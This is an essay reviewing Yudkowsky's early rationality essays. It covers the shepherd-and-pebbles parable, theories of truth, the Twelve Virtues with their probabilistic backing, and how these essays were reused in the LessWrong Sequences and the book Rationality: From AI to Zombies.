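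Then he nails a bucket to the gate. He drops in a pebble as each sheep leaves and takes one out as each sheep returns, and when the bucket is empty he goes to bed. It takes practice. One day he starts with pebbles already in the bucket, and another day he tosses in a few to amuse himself, and both times he spends hours looking for sheep that aren't there. Later a government delegate called Mark comes to confiscate the "magic" pebbles, and the shepherd and his apprentice, Autrey, try to explain how the bucket works. The argument in their conversation has four steps:

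1. The pebbles match the sheep because each passing sheep causes someone, or some device, to move a pebble. The influence runs one way, so adding a pebble doesn't create a sheep.
2. The method therefore works whether or not anyone believes in it. Autrey thought it was ridiculous until he saw it succeed.
3. People sometimes firmly expect one thing and then see another. The shepherd needs two names, so he calls whatever determines his predictions "belief" and whatever determines the results "reality".
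4. A belief is true when it matches reality, as an empty bucket matches an empty pasture. People get true beliefs by letting reality control them.

Steps 1 and 4 concern different properties of the bucket. Cause and effect explain why it is reliable, while the match between pebbles and sheep makes it accurate. If a shepherd threw in a random handful of pebbles and happened to get the right number, his bucket would be accurate that evening, but he would have no reason to trust it.

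Mark and Autrey represent philosophical positions that Yudkowsky rejects. Mark insists that buckets can interact only with other buckets, so the magic must come from several buckets having the same level. This parodies the *coherence theory*, which holds that a belief is true if it fits with a system of other beliefs. Mark then turns to relativism, saying that each person has a different "magic level" and each culture has a different truth. When the shepherd asks whether that claim is itself true, Mark says it is absolutely true.

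Autrey thinks that something inside a pebble must make it stand for a sheep. He calls this "special causal powers" and wonders whether organic pebbles would work better than silicon ones. Yudkowsky is probably mocking the philosopher John Searle, who argued that running a program can't give a computer understanding because it doesn't reproduce the causal powers of a brain. In response, the shepherd waits until Mark is holding a pebble, throws away another from the bucket, and declares Mark's hand to be part of the bucket. The total is still right, so the method still works.

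At the end of the story, Inspector Darwin proposes a test of Mark's claim that people create their own realities, and Mark steps off a cliff and dies.

### Does the story refute anyone?

The cliff is a good answer to someone who thinks that believing a thing makes it so, but not to a coherence theorist. The belief that people fall off cliffs fits with nearly everything else anyone believes, so a coherence theorist would also expect Mark to fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* gives a better objection. A claim may fit one person's beliefs while its opposite fits another's, so the coherence theory seems to make both true. Its defenders can avoid the contradiction by saying "true for her" and "true for him", but that makes them relativists.

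Mark also never asks how anyone could check whether a belief is true if truth is a match with something outside all our beliefs. This worry makes the rival views attractive, and Rasmussen (2018), in *Truth, correspondence theory of*, includes it among the standard challenges. Fennell, in *Pragmatism and Post-Truth*, credits both realists and their opponents with an important intuition, but argues that realism leads to radical scepticism and anti-realism to relativism. He prefers a pragmatism that treats every belief as open to correction. The shepherd does much the same when he finds a dead sheep and works out what went wrong with his bucket.

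Mark is a caricature of the philosophers, though Yudkowsky did not invent all of Mark's lines. Mark's most serious remark is that he understands what it means for a hypothesis to be elegant or falsifiable, but that calling it "true" seems only to mean that one really, really believes it. In *The Useful Idea of Truth* (2012), Yudkowsky attributes those words to Dale Carrico, with whom he had argued about the question.

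They also resemble *deflationism*, a respectable theory which holds that truth has no underlying nature for philosophers to discover, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Deflationism About Truth* explains. On this view, to call the sentence "snow is white" true is only to say that snow is white. The shepherd uses the same example, which comes from the logician Alfred Tarski: "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Yudkowsky intends it to support the *correspondence theory*, which holds that truth is a relation between a belief and reality, but deflationists like it just as much.

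A reader of the 2012 essay pointed out that Tarski offered such sentences as a test for theories of truth. An adequate theory has to imply all of them, and supporters of most theories say theirs does. Tarski's own definition is more elaborate. It starts with the conditions under which objects satisfy a phrase such as "x is white" and builds up to whole sentences. Yudkowsky accepted the point and changed his text to say that Tarski had "described" truth instead of "defined" it.

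The correspondence theory is strongest when it explains how a sentence can match the world without resembling it. The parts of "the cat is on the mat" stand for a cat, a mat and a relation between them, and the sentence combines them the way the world does. Correspondence is then no more mysterious than the fact that words are about things, so anyone who rejects it as mysterious has a problem with meaning in general. The theory also provides a general statement about truth, whereas deflationists have only a template, "'p' is true if and only if p", which is not a claim until someone replaces "p" with a sentence. In a 2009 survey that the Stanford Encyclopedia cites, 50.8% of philosophers at 99 leading departments favoured correspondence and 24.8% favoured deflationism, so Yudkowsky's naive view was the most popular among them.

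### What the idea of truth is for

*The Useful Idea of Truth* makes the case again with better examples. It begins with a psychological test in which a child watches Sally hide a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. Children under four say Sally will look in the box, where the marble is. Older children say she will look in the basket, because they can distinguish where Sally believes the marble is from where it actually is.

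Yudkowsky then asks whether anyone needs the word "true" as well. He imagines an AI that works alone and has no one to argue with. It expects daylight, sees a night sky, and corrects its records, all without a concept of truth. But it would need the concept to state general rules, for example that accurate maps are more likely to get people to the airport on time, or that nobody can draw an accurate map of a city with their eyes shut. These rules matter to anyone who wants to improve how they form beliefs. As another reader noted, deflationists also say that the word is useful for generalizing, so the argument shows why people need a word for truth without settling which theory of truth is right.

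Another example in the essay shows that step 3 of the parable is too narrow. A photon travelling into empty space will eventually be so far away that, because the universe is expanding, it can no longer affect us. Yudkowsky thinks it is still true that the photon exists. If so, reality includes more than whatever determines the results of our experiments.

Mathematics is harder for Yudkowsky's causal account of truth, because numbers can't cause anything in the way that a sheep releases a pebble by pushing a flap of cloth. In *Mixed Reference* (2012), he considers the claim that the numbers of apples in two piles multiply to six, and he answers that the apples and the rules of arithmetic together determine whether it is true. This is a sensible explanation of applied arithmetic, but it means that the causal account covers only half of the example. It would cover no part of a theorem about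 primes.

Moral claims are harder still. A correspondence theorist can say that they are neither true nor false, that they are all false, that they describe ordinary social facts, or that moral facts exist. The parable gives no reason to choose one over another. Some philosophers conclude that truth consists of different things in different subjects, but they have trouble with claims that mix subjects, such as "immoral acts take place in space and time."

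The bucket example works better for negative statements. Rasmussen mentions the puzzle of how "there are no hobbits" can correspond to anything real. An empty bucket also represents an absence, and the shepherd can rely on it without supposing that the absence of sheep is an object in the pasture.

### Chapman's pebbles

David Chapman (2020) retells the story in *The parable of the pebbles*, a page on his website Meaningness, to draw a different moral. He says he first met the parable in "The Simple Truth", although similar ones appear in textbooks from 1952 and 1986.

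Chapman begins by proving that the method works. In the morning there are no sheep outside and no pebbles in the bucket, so the two numbers are equal. Both rise by one when a sheep goes out and fall by one when a sheep comes in. They therefore stay equal, so whenever the bucket is empty, no sheep are outside.

Chapman then imagines a woman walking past on her way to a fair with a bucket of 37 pebbles, while 37 sheep happen to be grazing. Her pebbles are physically identical to the shepherd's, but they don't represent his sheep, because it is the shepherd who has been working to keep his pebbles matched to the flock. Chapman concludes that representation is a property of the whole history of shepherd, sheep, gate and bucket, not of the pebbles alone. He thinks the same is true of beliefs, and that they are therefore not things inside people's heads.

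He also points out that the proof assumes clear-cut pebbles and sheep. Soft stones break when they land in the bucket, so someone has to choose stones that are unlikely to crumble and decide whether a flake counts. A ewe may also go out pregnant and return with a lamb. If ten sheep leave and the shepherd takes out a pebble for each animal that comes back, including the lamb, the bucket will be empty while one sheep is still outside. Chapman's shepherd avoids this by noticing that the ewe has got thinner and adjusting the count, a judgement that the proof leaves out.

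Much of this is compatible with Yudkowsky's view. His shepherd also has to learn "pebblecraft", and his joke with Mark's hand shows that nothing inside a pebble makes it represent a sheep. Chapman does add that following a rational method takes judgement the method doesn't supply. But he goes too far when he says philosophers learned in the 1980s that no account of how brain states represent the world is possible even in principle. Some philosophers still defend causal accounts of the kind Yudkowsky needs.

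Chapman raises a better objection in a footnote. The bucket works through constant contact with the sheep, but people can think about things they have no contact with, or things that don't exist. A shepherd can wonder what would have happened if he had bought goats, for example, and neither version of the parable explains how such thinking is possible.

### The twelve virtues

"Twelve Virtues of Rationality" describes the habits of people who find truth. It is a few pages of aphorisms in the voice of a martial arts master who calls rationality "the Way". Some of the virtues restate results about probability, and others are advice that doesn't follow from any theorem.

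| Virtue | What it asks | Support from probability theory |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Want to stop being ignorant | None |
| Relinquishment | Give up false beliefs and the feelings that rest on them | Partial |
| Lightness | Follow the evidence at once | Strong |
| Evenness | Test welcome and unwelcome claims equally hard | Strong |
| Argument | Let other people correct you | None |
| Empiricism | Ask what each belief predicts | Partial |
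| Simplicity | Leave out needless detail | Strong |
| Humility | Prepare for your own mistakes | None |
| Perfectionism | Keep looking for smaller errors | None |
| Precision | Make narrow predictions and exact adjustments | Strong |
| Scholarship | Study many sciences | None |
| The void | Aim at the right answer above all | None |

Curiosity comes first because the other habits have no purpose without it. Yudkowsky says that a curious person must be ignorant and must also want to stop being ignorant, so being curious means wanting an answer that would end the curiosity. He distrusts people who confess their ignorance and then do nothing about it. The closest formal support for curiosity is I. J. Good's 1967 result that free information never lowers the expected value of an ideal reasoner's decision. But the laws of probability don't require anyone to look for new information, so the wish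 to look has to come from somewhere else.

Good's result also gives some support to relinquishment, the willingness to face experiences that might destroy a belief. Yudkowsky extends this virtue to emotions. When a piece of iron is coming towards your face, you should be afraid if it is hot and calm if it is cool. People can use probability theory to work out how likely the iron is to be hot, but not how to feel about it.

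For Yudkowsky, lightness means giving way to evidence as soon as one can see which way it points, instead of conceding a little at a time. The reason is conservation of probability. Suppose someone gives a claim a 30% chance but expects to give it either 60% or 90% next week, with equal probability. The average is 75%, so this person should give the claim a 75% chance today.

Evenness means not demanding more proof of claims one dislikes. Yudkowsky warns that if people pick out only the favourable evidence, they will know less the more data they gather. The bags of poker chips in the Bayes essay can illustrate this. Suppose someone draws twelve chips from a bag that is either 70% red or 70% blue, and gets four red and eight blue. The odds are about 30 to 1 that the bag is mostly blue, but a person who counts only the red chips will think they are 30 to 1 that it is mostly red. After 24 chips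 in the same proportions, the true odds are about 880 to 1 for blue, and this person will think they are 880 to 1 for red.

The essay illustrates the same virtue with its best-known image, a writer who starts by putting "And therefore, the sky is green!" at the bottom of a page. No argument added above it can make the conclusion more likely to be right, because its accuracy depends on how the writer chose it. Other people may still learn from the page, as a judge learns from a lawyer's brief, if they remember that the writer would have argued for green regardless.

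Empiricism is the habit of asking what you expect to experience. Suppose two people argue about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One means vibrations in the air and the other means hearing, but they expect the same things to happen in the forest. The likelihood ratio between their views is therefore always 1, so no observation could favour either of them. The further advice to drop beliefs that make no difference to experience is not a theorem, and Yudkowsky's later example of the distant photon is an exception to it.

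The lesson about bold theories also applies to precision. Suppose one person says that a quantity is between 1 and 100, another says it is between 40 and 50, and the answer is 42. If each spreads their probability evenly over the whole numbers in their range, the second person gave the right answer about nine times as much probability as the first. The case for simplicity is similar, because every extra detail is another chance to be wrong. If a chain of reasoning has a thousand independent steps, each 99.9% certain, the chance that every step is right is only about 37%.

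The last virtue has no name, although Yudkowsky calls it "the void" in his closing list. He takes the idea from *The Book of Five Rings*, in which the seventeenth-century Japanese swordsman Miyamoto Musashi wrote that a fighter who parries or strikes must intend to cut the enemy in the same movement. A fighter who thinks only about the parry will not manage the cut. Yudkowsky writes that a reasoner should likewise aim each step at the correct answer.

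Yudkowsky backs the mysticism with an argument. Suppose a person thinks it is rational to believe a Great Teacher, and the Teacher says that the sky is green. If the person looks up, sees blue, and decides that rationality requires believing it is green, they will never find the mistake. Any description of rationality could be wrong in this way, including, Yudkowsky says, "Bayesian decision theory." This is more cautious than the Bayes essay, which presents the theorem as a law.

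Read literally, though, the void conflicts with the Technical Explanation. Yudkowsky says it is futile for people who get the wrong answer to protest that they acted properly. But a well-calibrated forecaster who is 90% confident will be wrong one time in ten, and the protest is then justified. The rule makes sense only when applied to a person's results over many questions.

### Scripture and scholarship

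Readers disagree about whether this manner of writing helps. One admirer, who writes the website Seven Secular Sermons, turned the virtues into a poem that people could sing to the tune of "Amazing Grace" at events such as the Secular Solstice, a winter gathering for non-religious people. Another reader said the text required a leap of faith because it left out the steps leading to its conclusions. "The Simple Truth" divides readers too. The reviewer in *Glide Meditation #1* compared it to an absurdist play and found the ending funny, but spent most of the parable in "surprisingly intense frustration" because the shepherd could have explained his bucket at any time. One of the readers who praised *The Useful Idea of Truth* thought it considerably better than "The Simple Truth".

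The complaint about missing steps is fair. Yudkowsky gives the advice on perfectionism in the same tone as the advice on evenness, so a newcomer can't tell which of them has a proof behind it. He writes that anyone who doesn't seek perfection will halt before taking their first steps, but most people who learn the piano get past the first steps without seeking perfection. He also tells readers who can't do the mathematics that knowing it exists should be enough to rule out whims, so they have to take his word for that, even though he warns them against Great Teachers in the same essay.

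Academic philosophers had been writing about intellectual virtues since the 1980s. Ernest Sosa used the term for reliable abilities such as good eyesight and memory. Linda Zagzebski, in *Virtues of the Mind* (1996), used it for character traits, such as open-mindedness, that combine a desire for truth with reliable success in reaching it. Her definition is close to Yudkowsky's list, in which curiosity is the desire for truth and the virtue he calls the void requires actually reaching it.

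James Montmarquet argued that Aristotle and Einstein may have been about equally virtuous as thinkers, even though Einstein came much nearer the truth. Yudkowsky takes the opposite view in his discussion of humility, where he writes that "life is not graded on a curve" and that even the best physicist in ancient Greece could not calculate how an apple falls. Montmarquet's standard is better for deciding whom to admire or blame, but Yudkowsky's is more useful to someone still trying to answer a question.

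Both sides assume that people have stable intellectual traits to cultivate. Mark Alfano has challenged this, citing experiments in which a bag of sweets or a few minutes of a comedy film made people better at solving puzzles. If small changes in mood matter that much, practising the virtues may improve a person's reasoning less than changing the conditions in which they think.

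## How the essays found readers and fed the Sequences

The Bayes essay seems to have found the most readers of the four. In October 2007, in *Double Illusion of Transparency*, Yudkowsky called it "still one of my most popular works". He had wanted even schoolchildren to understand it, and he admits that they didn't. But he noted the same week in *Explainers Shoot High Aim Low* that undergraduates and professors found it useful.

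This is the author's own account, and it compares the essay only with his other writing. Recommendations from strangers are better evidence. In *Back to Basics*, a blogger describes being asked by a friend for an introduction to Bayesian statistics in May 2018 and having "instinctively reached for" Yudkowsky's. A logic teacher praised the essay in *Bayes' Theorum Explained Intuitively* (2014). The teacher had avoided explaining the theorem in class, partly from lack of experience using it, and found the essay through a series of links that began with Francis Spufford's *Unapologetic*, a book in defence of Christianity. Another blogger summarized the essay under its own title, *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem* (2012).

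A University of Colorado engineering course also seems to have used Yudkowsky's *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem*. The course website hosts a copy, and the web address suggests a date of spring 2021, about three years after Yudkowsky began telling readers to use a newer guide. The copy doesn't show whether any student had to read it.

The popular link blog kottke.org quoted the opening lines of the Virtues in a post also called *Twelve Virtues of Rationality*. LessWrong now has its own copies of the essays, and its members have voted the Virtues up to 374 points, the Technical Explanation to 74 and the Bayes essay to 69. Length may explain part of the gap, since the Virtues takes about 7 minutes to read and the Technical Explanation nearly an hour. The voters had also already joined the site, so the scores don't measure how well each essay attracted new readers.

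Some of these readers remembered the Virtues loosely, and apparently repeated Yudkowsky's slogans without quite understanding them. LessWrong's old wiki page *Virtues of rationality* describes curiosity as "the burning desire to pursue truth", although the essay ranks a burning itch to know above a solemn vow to pursue truth. The same page describes argument as challenging other people, whereas Yudkowsky mainly wanted readers to let other people challenge them.

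This evidence doesn't establish how many people read the essays, or how many of them later read the blog or worked on AI safety. The logic teacher wanted help with a hard topic, and the students in Colorado presumably wanted to pass a course.

### Inviting readers in

Yudkowsky worked hard to keep people reading. The Bayes essay had a calculator after each problem so that readers could try the calculation before seeing the answer. It also included BayesApplet, a small program by Christian Rovner, to help readers picture the probabilities. Yudkowsky advised anyone who lost track of the formula to forget it and think of a graph with all the women at the top and those who test positive at the bottom.

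Yudkowsky put jokes between the problems about a "Bayesian Conspiracy", a shadowy group of scientists that controls grants and tenure. Students could join through the Campus Crusade for Bayes, and nine silent figures were rumoured to be in charge. He tells readers in the introduction, "Soon you will be one of us", and at the end the Reverend Bayes declares the reader an initiate. The joke flatters people for finishing a lot of arithmetic, but it could also encourage them to admire the word "Bayesian" without doing the arithmetic, which was the original problem. Yudkowsky makes fun of this in the *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* by writing "Bayes" nine times in a row to get it out of everyone's system. He then says that the sacred syllable is meaningless except as an instruction to apply mathematics.

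He also made the essays easy to copy. Any nonprofit or school could use the Bayes essay in its courses for free, which may explain the copy in Colorado. On his website, he lets anyone redistribute the Technical Explanation and "The Simple Truth" as long as they credit him and leave the text unchanged. He also asks readers to consider blogging about the page. He ends each of the three longer essays by recommending the others, and after the Technical Explanation he adds that anyone who has read them all can move on to Overcoming Bias.

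### From long essays to daily posts

The economist Robin Hanson founded Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky joined him there in November 2006. Yudkowsky's first post, "The Martial Art of Rationality", took up the martial arts comparison that runs through the Virtues. He posted occasionally at first, then every day from August 2007 to May 2009. He suspected that a daily deadline would make him write faster, and he considers the experiment "a smashing success". By his account, the daily posts brought in around 250,000 pageviews a month. One reader may account for many pageviews, but much less is known about how many people read the earlier essays. In 2009 he moved his posts to the new community site LessWrong so that it would start with some content.

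He grouped about half of his posts from these years into linked series, which became known as the Sequences. *Original Sequences*, a page Rob Bensinger created, preserves an index of them. The first series, "Map and Territory", has nine entries, including "The Simple Truth" and the Bayes essay. The second, "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions", has 29 entries, and much of it retells the Technical Explanation in short instalments.

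The story of the heated plate shows how he did this. The 2005 essay opens with it, but Yudkowsky doesn't say exactly what the students did wrong until after the coloured lights and the bags of walnuts. Their vague talk about heat fit a huge range of possible temperatures.

Yudkowsky retold the story in August 2007 in *Fake Explanations*. The post focuses on one answer, "because of heat conduction", and argues that, used this way, it is no more informative than "magic". The post is much easier to follow than the essay, but it leaves out the calculation. Yudkowsky calls the answer "a disguised hypothesis of maximum entropy", meaning that it spreads probability evenly over every outcome, and relies on earlier posts to explain this.

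Invented numbers can restore the calculation. Suppose two students both use the words "heat conduction", and both think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has turned the plate round, in which case the side near the radiator would certainly be cool. The first student understands conduction, and gives an undisturbed plate only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being cooler on that side. When she feels that it is cool, the odds become about 100 to 1 that someone turned the plate. The second student would say "heat conduction" whichever side was cool, which amounts to giving an undisturbed plate a 50% chance of being cooler near the radiator. After feeling the same plate, he thinks there is only about a 0.2% chance that anyone turned it, so he doesn't discover the trick.

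This also answers an objection readers raised in the comments, that heat conduction, unlike magic, is a real mechanism with equations behind it. That is true of the theory, but the second student isn't using the theory. Another reader argued that someone who says "I don't know" has no chance of being right, while someone who guesses might be right. A third noted that the students' guess about strange metals was sensible, because a plate that was plastic near the radiator and metal further away could feel cooler on the near side.

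Yudkowsky answered both in a follow-up post, *Guessing the Teacher's Password*, by describing what a good student would think instead. She notices that the diffusion equation doesn't predict a cool near side and admits she is confused. Then she guesses that the near side may only *feel* cooler because it is made of a more insulating material, so she measures its temperature. When that idea fails, she considers holding a match to the plate to see how heat spreads through it. Guessing is fine if the guess leads to a test. The later version is better here because the 2005 essay explained what was wrong with the students' answers but gave much less guidance on what the students should have done next.

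The table shows where Yudkowsky reused other passages. Most of the later posts date from July to September 2007.

| Passage in the essays | Later post | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Being more confused by fiction than by reality | "Your Strength as a Rationalist" | A general remark becomes a story: Yudkowsky explains away an odd report about an ambulance crew, then learns that it was false |
| The dragon in the garage | "Belief in Belief" | Adds the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people may think it is good to believe something they don't really believe |
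| Beliefs as anticipations, and the tree falling in the forest | "Making Beliefs Pay Rent" | Combines the two and tells readers to evict beliefs that predict nothing |
| Spee's witches | "Conservation of Expected Evidence" | Gives the rule an equation and a new name |
| Phlogiston | "Fake Causality" | Uses diagrams of cause and effect to show how people count the same evidence twice |
| Vitalism | "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions" | Very little |
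| Emergence | "The Futility of Emergence" | Very little |
| "And therefore, the sky is green!" | "The Bottom Line" | The writer becomes a clever arguer, hired to say which of two boxes holds a diamond |
| Light travelling from the Sun to a shoelace to the eye | "What Is Evidence?" | An aside in a comic dialogue becomes the basis for a definition of evidence |

The passages on vitalism and emergence needed little work because they were already short and self-contained. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky usually replaced an abstract point with a story or added an idea from someone else's research. He treated the Virtues differently, quoting it as a preacher would quote scripture. In "The Meditation on Curiosity", for example, he introduces a quotation from it with "As it is written".

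The idea behind the 2002 chat, that words are a disguised form of Bayesian inference, took the longest to reappear. Yudkowsky set it out in early 2008 in "A Human's Guide to Words", a series of 28 posts. In one of them, "Disguised Queries", factory workers sort blue egg-shaped objects, which they call "bleggs", from red cubes, which they call "rubes". Bleggs usually contain one valuable metal and rubes another. A worker who asks whether an odd purple object is a blegg really wants to know what is inside it. The word is useful because it lets people infer features they can't see from ones they can.

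The posts also explain when such a word works well. Ideally, once a worker knows an object is a blegg, learning its colour doesn't help the worker predict its shape. The same condition allowed a doctor to add up the decibels from three cancer tests. Yudkowsky was therefore right in 2002 that his listener needed Bayes' theorem first.

### What the Sequences added

The essays make a few points at length, and a reader who gets lost halfway through has to go back. A daily post makes one point, and readers can reply to it the same day. Readers sometimes used Yudkowsky's own methods against him. In the comments on *Double Illusion of Transparency*, he wrote that he had loved Richard Feynman's popular book *QED* at nine, but that it hadn't taught him "a single bit of physics". A reader answered that if the book had made him assign a higher probability to some real physical effect, it had taught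 him physics even in the sense of the Technical Explanation. The reader added that whether it had taught him a whole bit depended on how much the probability went up. To teach him one bit, the book would have had to double the probability.

The Sequences also cover many more subjects than the essays. The essays mention a few common errors in judging probabilities, while the posts deal with dozens of biases and with the group pressures that turn a good cause into a cult. Another 38 posts discuss what moral claims mean, and 26 discuss what would make a future worth living in. Others discuss consciousness, evolution and quantum physics. Very little of this follows from the four essays. They supplied a theory of evidence and many of the best examples, but Yudkowsky needed other arguments for his views on ethics and the mind.

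Yudkowsky later found fault with the posts too, according to *Rationality: Abridged* (2018), a summary by a reader named Michael. He wished he had written more about practising the skills and making everyday decisions, and less about theory and belief. He also wished he had organized the material better and written more courteously. The first regret applies equally to the essays, which teach readers how to judge a theory but hardly ever how to decide what to do.

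### Interludes in a book

In 2015 Bensinger edited the Sequences into an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which has six parts and about 1,750 pages. All four essays appear as interludes between the parts. "The Simple Truth" comes after the first part, the Bayes essay after the third, the Technical Explanation after the fourth and the Virtues after the fifth.

This order reverses Yudkowsky's original plan. In 2003 he thought Bayes' theorem was the beginning of everything he wanted to teach, but by 2007 he had decided it wasn't. Someone who reads from the start gets through half the book, including the posts on words, before reaching the mammography problem. The heated plate appears in the first part, long before the essay it came from. The book's version of the Bayes essay, *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, is abridged, and the editor notes that the original had many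 interactive elements.

Those elements had problems on the website too. By May 2018 Yudkowsky had put a notice at the top of the Bayes essay saying that some of the applets no longer worked and that a "vastly improved" guide had made the page obsolete. He sent readers to Arbital, a site for explanations that he had helped to create, and added, "Seriously. I mean it." *Back to Basics* approves of the Arbital guide, which asks readers how much they already know and adjusts the explanation to suit them. Yudkowsky had to do this by trial and error in the 2002 chat. LessWrong took over Arbital's pages in 2025.

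People are still looking for a gentler way to teach Bayes' theorem. In *Bayes For Everyone*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the writer reports once scoring 800 on the quantitative section of the GRE, an American exam for graduate school, yet feeling queasy while typing out the definition of a likelihood. The writer uses pictures instead, because so much of the brain is devoted to vision. If notation can make someone with such a high score queasy, Yudkowsky was probably right to leave the formula until the end of his essay.
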